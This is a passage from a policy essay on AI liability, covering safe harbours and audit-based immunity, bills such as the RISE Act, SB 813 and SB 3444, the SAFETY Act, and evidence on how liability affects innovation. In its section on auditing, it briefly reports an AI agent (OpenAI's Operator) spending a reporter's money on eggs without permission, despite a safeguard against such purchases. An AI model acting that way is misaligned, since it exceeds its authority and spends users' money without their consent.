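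Anthropic's total sales rose anyway. When it filed confidentially for its share sale, it was reporting annualised revenue of $47 billion, more than three times the February figure, and investors had valued it at about $965 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company passed OpenAI around the same time to become the most valuable AI start-up.

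The figures show that a leading developer could lose a major government customer and keep growing quickly, but they don't establish that customers rewarded the refusal. Anthropic was also selling a popular coding tool and increasingly capable models, and its sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. A better test of the label's effect would compare sales to military contractors, who came under pressure to drop Claude, with sales to similar businesses that had no military work. Even that test would measure only how buyers respond to limits on a model's use, and a model with strict limits could still be unreliable or easy to steal.

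Anthropic's warnings are weaker evidence than its sales. Its prospectus says the government's actions and attitudes could reduce the company's revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "political backlash" over the company's views on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean a loss has occurred or is likely.

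There is even less evidence on hiring. Researchers may prefer to work for a company they consider responsible, but Anthropic warns in its filing that speaking out on AI policy could expose employees to visa restrictions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing identifies no completed action of this kind.

Courts have disagreed about how far the government can go in excluding Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish Anthropic by telling other agencies and contractors to avoid the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. On 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a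 2018 procurement law. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

A smaller developer might not be able to afford the same refusal. If military contracts made up half its sales, it could lose half its revenue, along with any contractors that left. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the decision could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, which would make other customers less likely to learn which developers had refused.

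## Should good safety practice protect a developer from lawsuits?

A government can also reward safer developers by limiting the lawsuits they face. A safe harbour is legal protection for a company that meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit or publishing a safety plan. It costs taxpayers nothing directly, but victims may bear losses that the developer would otherwise have paid for.

### Immunity, caps and presumptions

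Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $6 billion accident. Under strict liability, its developer expects to pay $60 million a year in damages. The state offers full immunity to any developer that passes an audit, which costs $15 million a year including the safeguards it requires. The developer takes the audit because passing cuts its expected costs by $45 million a year.

The required safeguards cut the chance of an accident to 0.7%. This prevents $18 million of expected harm, so they are worth their cost. Victims' expected losses are still $42 million a year, and nobody will compensate them. For another $10 million, the developer could install a monitoring system that the audit doesn't require. This would cut the chance to 0.4% and prevent another $18 million of expected harm. With full immunity, however, installing the system would not save the developer any money in court.

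A damages cap preserves some of the incentive. The table assumes that the developer has passed the audit and that the cap is $2 billion per accident.

| Protection | Expected damages without monitoring | Expected damages with monitoring | Saving | Spends $10m on monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42m | $24m | $18m | Yes |
| Damages cap | $14m | $8m | $6m | No |
| Full immunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

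With a $4 billion cap, the saving would be $12 million, and the developer would install the system. But, as with the cap on nuclear operators' liability, it would still have no reason to reduce the damage from $6 billion to $4 billion.

A presumption of reasonable care matters only under negligence. The court assumes that a developer that passed the audit was careful, and the claimant has to prove otherwise. Suppose that when the monitoring system is missing, claimants succeed two times in three by showing that a reasonable developer would have installed it, and that they never succeed when it is present. The system then saves the developer $28 million a year, so the developer pays for it. If claimants succeeded only one time in five, the saving would be $8.4 million, too little to justify installing it. A presumption therefore preserves the incentive only if claimants can get evidence and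 courts are willing to look beyond the audit.

Each of these protections is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. If claimants won 24% of the time, as in the earlier negligence example, the developer would expect to pay $14.4 million without the audit, so even full immunity wouldn't justify a $15 million audit. A state that wants developers to volunteer for audits may therefore have to make developers easier to sue first.

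### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients. Anyone who builds such a product, controls its design or sells it under their own brand would be immune from civil liability for its errors, and state law couldn't override this immunity.

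In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any hidden text it receives before a user's question. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

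The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer can also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new fault, but only if the missing update causes the harm. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product misses a certain kind of tumour, and publishes nothing. A patient harmed by the fault on 20 March probably can't sue the developer. A patient harmed on 10 April, after the deadline, can sue if a warning would have led the doctor to find the tumour.

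The bill is based on the idea that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools and need information to do so. This makes sense for a lawyer, who can look up every case an AI system cites, but less sense for a radiologist who uses a model because it detects patterns people can't see. If the radiologist took reasonable care and the model was wrong, the patient would have no claim against the radiologist or the developer. The bill also requires disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that accurately described a serious weakness could keep its immunity.

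The bill was written to take effect in December 2025 but has not become law. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

### California's SB 813

California considered much broader protection. The first version of SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence in court if the model injured somebody or damaged property. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "civil immunity".

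Legislators removed the liability shield from the bill before passing it. The law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors designated by the state. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designation, and no developer has to hire an IVO. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

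A jury can therefore hear about the audit, but it doesn't have to presume that the developer was careful. Courts would probably have admitted this evidence anyway, so the law gives developers little new reason to pay for an audit. An audit could even hurt a developer that ignored the auditor's criticisms, because a claimant could use them to show that the developer knew about a fault.

Other states have taken up the idea. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't shield them completely. Virginia is studying the model, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo audits by licensed IVOs.

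### Illinois SB 3444

Under the most generous of these proposals, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), developers only had to publish and follow their own safety plans. The bill applied to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a person did it.

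The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for such harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. The protocol had to cover subjects such as testing, cybersecurity and danger thresholds, but the bill set no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

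The size threshold would have let a developer owe less for a larger accident. A developer that had published a protocol and was careless but not reckless could have owed the full amount if its agent did $900 million of damage to other people's property, but would have owed nothing if the damage came to $1.1 billion. The bill would have weakened deterrence most for accidents costing a few billion dollars, which a large developer can afford, and less for disasters whose damages it couldn't pay anyway.

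OpenAI testified in support of the bill, while Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low bar for developers because intent would be hard to prove in a case involving AI.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois senate that it did not support the liability provision in SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the company said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had been "silent" on that part. This is hard to accept, since protection from liability was the bill's main effect and its sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill missed its deadlines and returned to the senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*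 (2026).

Illinois then adopted nearly the opposite policy. SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, to have outside auditors check each year that they follow them. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Two leading developers were therefore willing to accept audits without immunity in exchange, which weakens the argument that a state has to offer immunity.

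### What protection could achieve

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) presents openness as the main benefit of safe harbours. A developer that expects lawsuits has reason to avoid writing down its models' faults, just as some hacked companies avoid putting their findings in writing when they investigate a breach, and immunity removes that reason. A narrower rule could have much the same effect by keeping audit reports out of court while still allowing victims to sue, but victims would lose some of their best evidence.

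Another advantage is that developers can learn from a published standard, before release, what the law requires. Under negligence, a developer may find out only when a jury decides, years after the release. Knowing in advance gives it less reason to take excessive care or abandon a useful product for fear of a mistaken verdict.

Protection could also make it cheaper to enter the market, since one long lawsuit can ruin a start-up. But an audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A start-up that expects to pay $3 million a year in damages wouldn't buy the $15 million audit, so it would remain exposed to lawsuits from which its larger rival was protected. Protection helps new companies only if the price of qualifying depends on a developer's size or on the risk its models create.

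### Who checks the developer?

As with other kinds of certification, developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling securities could shop around for a good rating, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. Immunity makes a lenient auditor more valuable to a developer. In the audit example, a pass is worth $60 million a year, four times what the audit costs.

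Supporters of private auditing often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that a toaster's buyers are usually the people it could burn, so they want a strict test, whereas much of the risk from a frontier model falls on third parties. Fire insurers also funded the laboratory when it began in 1894, and they lost money if it approved a dangerous product. Weil would make insurers the auditors again by requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

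California's law lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the developer, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying extra for a pass, but an auditor that fails a client may still lose that client's next contract. The state can end a lenient auditor's designation. Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to second-guess the auditors would have little need for them. This is slightly overstated, because rechecking a few audits takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them. Rechecks were part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

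A more basic problem is that nobody yet has a reliable test for good safety practice. Haykel warns that safeguards can become obsolete within weeks or months, so a certificate could protect a developer from lawsuits after its safeguards had stopped working. Even the developer's own checks can miss simple failures. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent such purchases.

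California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations made a similar point in a letter opposing a related state bill, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes them as saying that the field lacks standards for both audits and auditors' conduct. The same facts make it hard to justify giving a developer immunity for passing an audit.

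Haykel also considers narrower protection, such as immunity only from claims by users and businesses that chose the certified product. Bystanders could still sue, which would preserve the incentive to prevent harm where market pressure is weakest. But this protection might not persuade many developers to accept an audit. They would gain little from it because their terms of use already limit what they owe to customers.

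### The SAFETY Act

The United States has offered a bargain of this kind since 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies worried that lawsuits could ruin them if they sold a bomb detector or security service that failed to stop an attack. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, known as the SAFETY Act.

Companies apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which offers two levels of protection. The first, designation, bars punitive damages and caps the company's liability after a terrorist attack at an amount of insurance that the department sets. The second, certification, adds a presumption that the company has a complete defence. A claimant can overcome it only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the information the company gave the department. This presumption is much closer to immunity than the presumption of reasonable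 care described above is.

The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including security programmes at sports stadiums, so companies value the protection. There is much less evidence about how the protection affects safety. The Act applies only when the secretary of homeland security determines that an attack was terrorism, and no court seems to have used it to decide a victim's claim.

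The Act came closest to being tested in court after the mass shooting at a Las Vegas music festival in 2017. The gunman fired from a hotel belonging to MGM Resorts, and the department had certified the festival's security contractor. MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking courts to declare that the Act barred their claims against it. It settled in 2019 for up to $800 million, before any court had ruled on the question. Nobody knows how many of the approved products would have reached the market without the Act, or whether their sellers became less careful afterwards.

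The Act is also an imperfect template for AI. A government department reviews each application, so sellers can't choose a lenient auditor, and they must still carry insurance that can pay victims. The products it covers reduce a danger that somebody else creates. A similar law would be a fairly good fit for AI tools that detect cyberattacks, but a frontier model can help the attacker as well as the defender.

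## Does stronger liability slow useful innovation?

Congress passed the SAFETY Act because it feared that lawsuits would keep useful products off the market. Critics of AI liability have the same worry. Economic theory partly supports them, because a developer under full liability pays for all the harm its system causes but can't charge for all the benefits it provides.

### Benefits the developer can't collect

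Suppose an AI system would create $3 billion in benefits. The developer would earn $0.5 billion of that, and the rest would go to others, such as customers who would have paid more than the price and scientists who build on the results. The system would also cause $0.8 billion of expected harm to third parties. Releasing it would leave society $2.2 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $0.3 billion, so it wouldn't release the system.

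The developer in this example keeps a sixth of the value it creates, which may be unrealistically high. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

Either reducing the developer's liability or paying it a subsidy of just over $0.3 billion would bring the system to market, but the subsidy would better preserve its incentive to take care. The developer receives the subsidy whether or not an accident happens, so it still saves the full cost of every accident it prevents. The table compares four policies for a case in which the developer could spend $80 million on a precaution that cuts the expected harm by $120 million.

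| Policy | Releases the system? | Takes the precaution? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | No | – | 0 |
| Developer bears 60% of the harm | Yes | No | $2.20bn |
| No liability | Yes | No | $2.20bn |
| Full liability and a $310m subsidy | Yes | Yes | $2.24bn |

The subsidy moves money from taxpayers to the developer, so it doesn't count as a loss to society. But taxes discourage work and investment. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra 20 cents, raising $310 million for the subsidy costs it $62 million, more than the $40 million the precaution gains. The case for a subsidy over weaker liability therefore depends on how much harm precautions can prevent.

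Setting the subsidy is also difficult. If a second system also earned $0.5 billion and did $0.8 billion of harm, but its total benefits to society were only $0.7 billion, the same $310 million subsidy would bring it to market and leave society $0.1 billion worse off. To tell the two systems apart, the government has to estimate benefits that nobody pays for before anyone has used either system.

It could instead pay each developer the full value of the benefits it doesn't capture, which is $2.5 billion for the first system and $0.2 billion for the second. Each developer would then make the right decision by itself, but the first subsidy would be eight times as large as necessary. Paying only what is necessary requires knowing the developer's finances, and a developer that would have released its system anyway has an incentive to claim that it needs the subsidy.

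### When a slower pace is better

Delaying a technology means losing some of its benefits, but it can also give people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back.

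Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that there will be a disaster and assumes that, if there is one, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when a year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from using it that year. At the start, the chance of a disaster within a year is about 1%. If one happened, half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, so using it for that year carries a 0.5% risk of getting stuck with it. Suppose a stuck sector would suffer yearly damage worth three times its output, and the damage would grow as the technology improved. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the loss would be equivalent to about 193 years of the sector's present output. A 0.5% risk of that is an expected loss of nearly a full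 year's output, so the sector should wait.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the expected loss is more than five years' output, because the damage grows faster too. When the possible damage is large, faster progress therefore justifies slower adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

Those figures are sensitive to the assumptions. In the model, the damage continues forever and grows almost as fast as the 4% discount rate, which makes its total discounted value enormous. If people could repair the damage within ten years, the best pace of adoption would be much faster. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that preventing misuse could also justify faster adoption.

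Their more general result is that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. Liability that slows them down may therefore correct a mistake. A tax could do the same, but the right tax differs between sectors, and the government would have to estimate the damage in each one beforehand. Courts can measure harm after it happens, although that doesn't help when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

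The model also assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that they may learn only by using the technology. Suppose a system brings $1 billion of benefits a year but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it does $4 billion of damage a year. Releasing it for one year loses $0.2 billion on average. But if that year reveals whether the system is harmful, and the developer can withdraw it, there is a 70% chance that it proves harmless and brings another $1 billion the following year. The release is then worth an average of $0.5 billion over the two years. If the developer can't withdraw the system, the release loses an average of $0.4 billion instead.

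Gans's argument is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, because the developer will hear about the mistakes and can correct them within days. It is much less convincing for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the first clear evidence of a problem might be an attack.

### Evidence from research and patents

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large study of liability and innovation in 1993. They compared liability costs with research spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15% at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels.

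This comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because inventive companies also attract more lawsuits. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, acknowledges this problem but still emphasises that very high liability shuts innovation down. He also doubts that customers always wanted to pay for the safety improvements that moderate liability encouraged.

Medical malpractice law offers a better test, because American states limited damages at different times. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied patents from 1985 to 2005 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%. Patenting of similar instruments outside medicine didn't change. If liability mainly held innovation back, the caps should have increased medical patenting.

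Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that lower the risk of injury, which gives inventors a reason to develop them. Consistent with this, the effect was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue often, and small in dentistry. But the caps had no significant effect on the most-cited fifth of patents, so liability doesn't seem to have produced more breakthroughs.

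The doctors in this study faced the lawsuits, but other people did most of the inventing. The closest equivalent in AI is a hospital or law firm that pays more for a reliable model because it would be liable for the model's mistakes. The study provides less evidence about what happens when victims sue the developer.

### What happened when suppliers were sued

Critics have better evidence in the history of medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had much more money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the market for all kinds of implants.

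Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose failures could have distorted the result. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by about 35% relative to the other devices. The decline affected large and small companies, and both valuable and minor inventions.

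The fall was steeper for American companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This suggests that the shortage of materials contributed to the fall, not just a loss of interest in implants. DuPont's own patenting didn't measurably decline.

A supplier has little to lose by leaving a small, risky market. Suppose it makes $1 billion a year in profit, $1 million of it from selling polymer to implant makers, and expects those sales to bring $5 million a year in legal costs. It could raise its price, but it doesn't know which implants are safe, so careful customers would help pay for lawsuits over careless customers' implants. Stopping sales is simpler and costs only 0.1% of its profit.

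Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost inventions in just four kinds of device, including pacemakers and artificial hips, cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They describe this figure as illustrative, and it doesn't fully count the injuries that would have been avoided by having fewer faulty devices.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, testing or making the implants and their materials weren't defective. Patenting recovered within four or five years, but the exemption may not have been the only reason, since implant makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover some suppliers' legal costs. Patenting didn't then rise above its usual level to make up for the earlier drop, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

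Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the lawsuit did. The company's patenting didn't slow, and the devices it introduced during and after the lawsuit were safer than earlier ones.

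These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, a long time in medicine and even longer relative to the pace of AI development. Lawyers may contribute to the delay by warning that a claimant could use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer would find it harder to hold back new designs, since it replaces its models every few months anyway.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

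Lawsuits against American vaccine makers rose suddenly in the early 1980s, mostly over the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Three manufacturers faced four lawsuits in 1980 and 73 in 1984, according to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). Claims in 1984 totalled $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine, according to a passage quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Claimants rarely receive everything they ask for, but manufacturers couldn't be sure of that.

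By 1986 the United States had only two makers of DTP vaccine left, and one each for the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Lawsuits were one reason, along with rising production costs and a small market.

That year Congress created a compensation programme for people injured by childhood vaccines. They claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and can sue the manufacturer only in limited circumstances. An executive at Lederle, a manufacturer, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that new lawsuits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. The executive said the vaccine's price was 13% lower than in 1986, even including a tax of $4.56 a dose.

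Kim and colleagues compared childhood vaccines covered by the law with other vaccines from 1980 to 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose significantly, but companies didn't generally start more clinical trials. The law seems to have kept existing vaccines available without doing much to encourage new ones.

Kim and colleagues also studied what happened when Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began paying for certain other vaccines. This increased production three to six times as much as the 1986 law did, and companies invested more in research. The two policies covered different vaccines and didn't cost the same, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it supports the case for subsidies, because paying for a product's benefits did more for innovation than removing its liability.

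The evidence on light aircraft is less clear. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits for the decline, including some over aircraft they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the manufacturer once a small aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna then resumed making small piston-engined aircraft, which it had stopped doing in 1986, and by 2000 the industry was shipping about 2,800 aircraft a year.

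Aircraft shipments began to recover soon after the law changed, but the economy was also booming, and shipments never came close to their 1978 level. Recession, expensive fuel and a large stock of used aircraft probably contributed to the earlier collapse.

Safety doesn't appear to have suffered. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident after it passed the 18-year limit, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Manufacturers also remained fully liable for new aircraft, so they still had a reason to design them well.

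### Redirecting innovation or stopping it

Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, found that liability led companies in the same industry both to invest in safer medical devices and to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial.

One difference is the size of the legal costs relative to the product's sales. According to an article on the economics website Econlib, G. D. Searle and Company won four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device in a single year, but spent $1.5 million defending them. That was about 14% of the product's annual sales of $11 million, and Searle stopped selling the device.

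The effect of liability also depends on whether a company can reduce its legal costs by being more careful. A surgical device can be designed more safely, and a surgeon who fears lawsuits will pay for the safer design. But DuPont couldn't redesign other companies' implants. Vaccine makers could warn patients, but a 1985 Cato Institute article argued that courts seemed ready to make them pay no matter what warning they gave. When extra care doesn't reduce legal costs, a company can only raise prices, sell less or stop selling the product.

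A product's novelty can make its maker's liability larger than it should be. Viscusi asked a sample of state judges to choose which of two drugs a pharmaceutical company should market. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere between zero and one in 50,000. Across 3 million patients, the old drug would kill 30 people and the new one about 20. Yet 57% of the judges chose the old drug, explaining that companies receive less blame for familiar hazards.

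In another experiment, mock jurors awarded punitive damages against a company because it had weighed the cost of a safety feature against its benefits, even though it had used the government's own method. Frontier developers face a similar danger because their products are new and they publish their own risk estimates.

### Small developers

A large developer can spread legal costs over more customers than a start-up can. A lawsuit that costs $2 million to defend would take 40% of a year's revenue from a start-up with sales of $5 million, but 0.02% from a company with sales of $10 billion. The case of the Copper-7 suggests that legal costs can end a product even when the company wins every lawsuit. Investors may avoid a start-up that could face such costs.

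Expected damages are less of a disadvantage for start-ups, because they depend on how much harm a developer does. If a start-up is as careful as its rival and has a thousandth as many users, it should expect roughly a thousandth of the damages. A start-up is also more likely to be unable to pay the damages it owes. Exempting small developers would give them even less reason to be careful, and could encourage large companies to leave their riskiest work to small partners.

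Reducing the cost of lawsuits would be a more precise remedy than reducing damages. Weil and Arnold suggest letting developers, users and intermediaries divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. For common, minor harms, a fund like the one for vaccines could also replace unpredictable legal bills with a known charge. The charge should reflect risk, as the early vaccine tax did. From 1988 to 1992, the tax on the DTP vaccine was 76 times the tax on a vaccine without the whooping cough component, which had caused most of the controversy.

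Many AI start-ups build products on another company's frontier model, so their position resembles that of the implant makers. A frontier developer that feared lawsuits over medical chatbots could stop serving small medical companies and lose very little revenue. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen, because the risks are hard to predict and many start-ups would go bankrupt before paying a large claim.

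But a frontier developer has more control than DuPont had. It can test how its model answers medical questions, monitor how customers use it and correct mistakes after the sale. It can also voluntarily take on some of its customers' risks, as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have done since 2023 by promising to cover certain copyright claims against business customers. An exemption like the one in the 1998 law would suit a company that supplies only computer chips or cloud storage. It would be harder to justify for the company that trained the model, because the model's behaviour often causes the harm.

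### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't update the copies, take them back or see how people use them. Anyone can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The developer therefore has little control over later harm, much like the polymer suppliers.

The developer of an open-weight model also collects an unusually small share of the benefits. Suppose a model saves researchers and businesses $500 million a year, earns its developer $10 million and contributes to $30 million of harm. Full liability would stop the release and cost society $470 million a year. The developer couldn't cover the $30 million by raising its price, as a company that sells access could, because it gives the weights away.

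The developer controls what it releases and when. It can remove information about dangerous pathogens from the training data, test how easily someone could strip out the safeguards, or offer the model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. Holding the developer liable only for harms it could have foreseen and prevented by such precautions would reward it for taking them, without making it pay for harm from every later use. In Gans's model, the case for releasing a technology early is weaker when nobody can undo the release.

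Holding developers liable only for the additional harm their models cause would protect most open-weight releases, because these are less capable than models already in circulation. The first developer to release a model with a given dangerous capability would face the most liability. That developer may also be able to do the most good, so a public grant for the release would sometimes be worthwhile. Awarding the grant only after independent testing would avoid paying developers to take unexamined risks.

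### Delayed benefits in medicine and science

When people die because a useful system arrived late, their families usually can't sue anyone. If a model would help researchers develop a drug that saves 5,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 10,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. A court calculating damages would count the patients injured by the model but not those deaths.

Unequal liability rules could make this worse. Suppose that in every 10,000 scans radiologists miss 50 cancers, ten of them through carelessness, while an AI system misses 30. If radiologists are liable only for negligence but the AI's developer is strictly liable, replacing the radiologists triples the number of missed cancers that somebody has to pay for, from ten to 30, even though 20 fewer patients go undiagnosed. A hospital would have to pay extra for the safer option because the law holds it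 to a stricter standard.

Courts could judge both by the same standard and reserve strict liability for harm to third parties. Weil and Arnold, who favour liability in general, accept that excessive litigation is most worrying in healthcare, where patients often suffer injuries even with proper care. They think this problem is much smaller for extreme risks, because catastrophes are rare and easy to recognise. A developer is unlikely to face many lawsuits that mistakenly allege a catastrophe such as a power grid attack.

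Liability also doesn't have to delay every use of a model. A developer worried about misuse can serve vetted hospitals and laboratories first. Much of the scientific benefit would then come without delay. The delay would mainly hold back researchers outside established institutions and discoveries that nobody thought to look for.

### Competition with China

Some opponents of liability argue that it would slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carry on. The implant study found that American companies' patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which gives this argument some support. The National Academy of Sciences also concluded in 1990 that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing contraceptives, partly because of rising liability costs.

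Product liability usually depends on where a product is sold, however, so a foreign company that sells in the United States faces American law too. The implant makers suffered because their American suppliers withdrew, not because American courts treated them more strictly than foreign sellers. The argument is stronger when the competitor is a Chinese developer with no American assets, which could ignore a court's judgment, or one that publishes its model's weights without selling anything. But an American business that used such a model could still be liable for the harm it caused, with no developer to share the damages. That would give the business a reason to prefer a supplier that could pay.

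The Chinese companies that American developers compete with also have legal duties at home. Since 2023 China has made providers of public AI services responsible for the content their services generate and required many of them to pass security assessments. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay damages for images that infringed copyright. The rules serve political censorship as well as safety, and may do little to prevent catastrophic accidents.

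How much liability would slow American developers depends on what it made them do. Moving another 6% of a company's research computing from capability work to safety would double the share Anthropic reported. If progress were proportional to computing, the company would lose about three weeks of capability progress a year. Holding every new model for three months of testing would cost more in sales, but the company could train the next model in the meantime.

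Some precautions would help the United States compete. A developer that had to pay for harm done with a stolen model would spend more on security, which would also make its models harder for a foreign government to steal. Precautions that only delay a release would not help in this way.

If leading in AI makes the whole country safer, developers aren't fully paid for that benefit, just as they aren't for the scientific discoveries in the first example. The government can pay them for it through defence contracts, research grants or cheaper electricity for data centres. Weakening liability would also support the industry, but the people injured by its products would bear the cost, and the developers that did the most harm would save the most.

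## Are lawsuits enough without safety rules?

With lawsuits alone, a developer chooses its own precautions and pays afterwards if they fail. A safety rule requires a precaution beforehand, and a developer that ignores the rule can face a penalty even if no accident happens. American law uses both approaches. A cyclist doesn't need a licence but may have to pay damages for careless riding, while a company needs federal permission to run a nuclear reactor.

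### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer could escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than safety rules when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because each company can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm. Companies usually do have a better understanding of everyday AI failures. A developer can study millions of conversations with its chatbot, and a travel agency knows which wrong answers lose it bookings. Their advantage is much smaller for catastrophic risks, because Anthropic's own tests for them were often inconclusive and governments have classified knowledge about weapons that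 developers lack.

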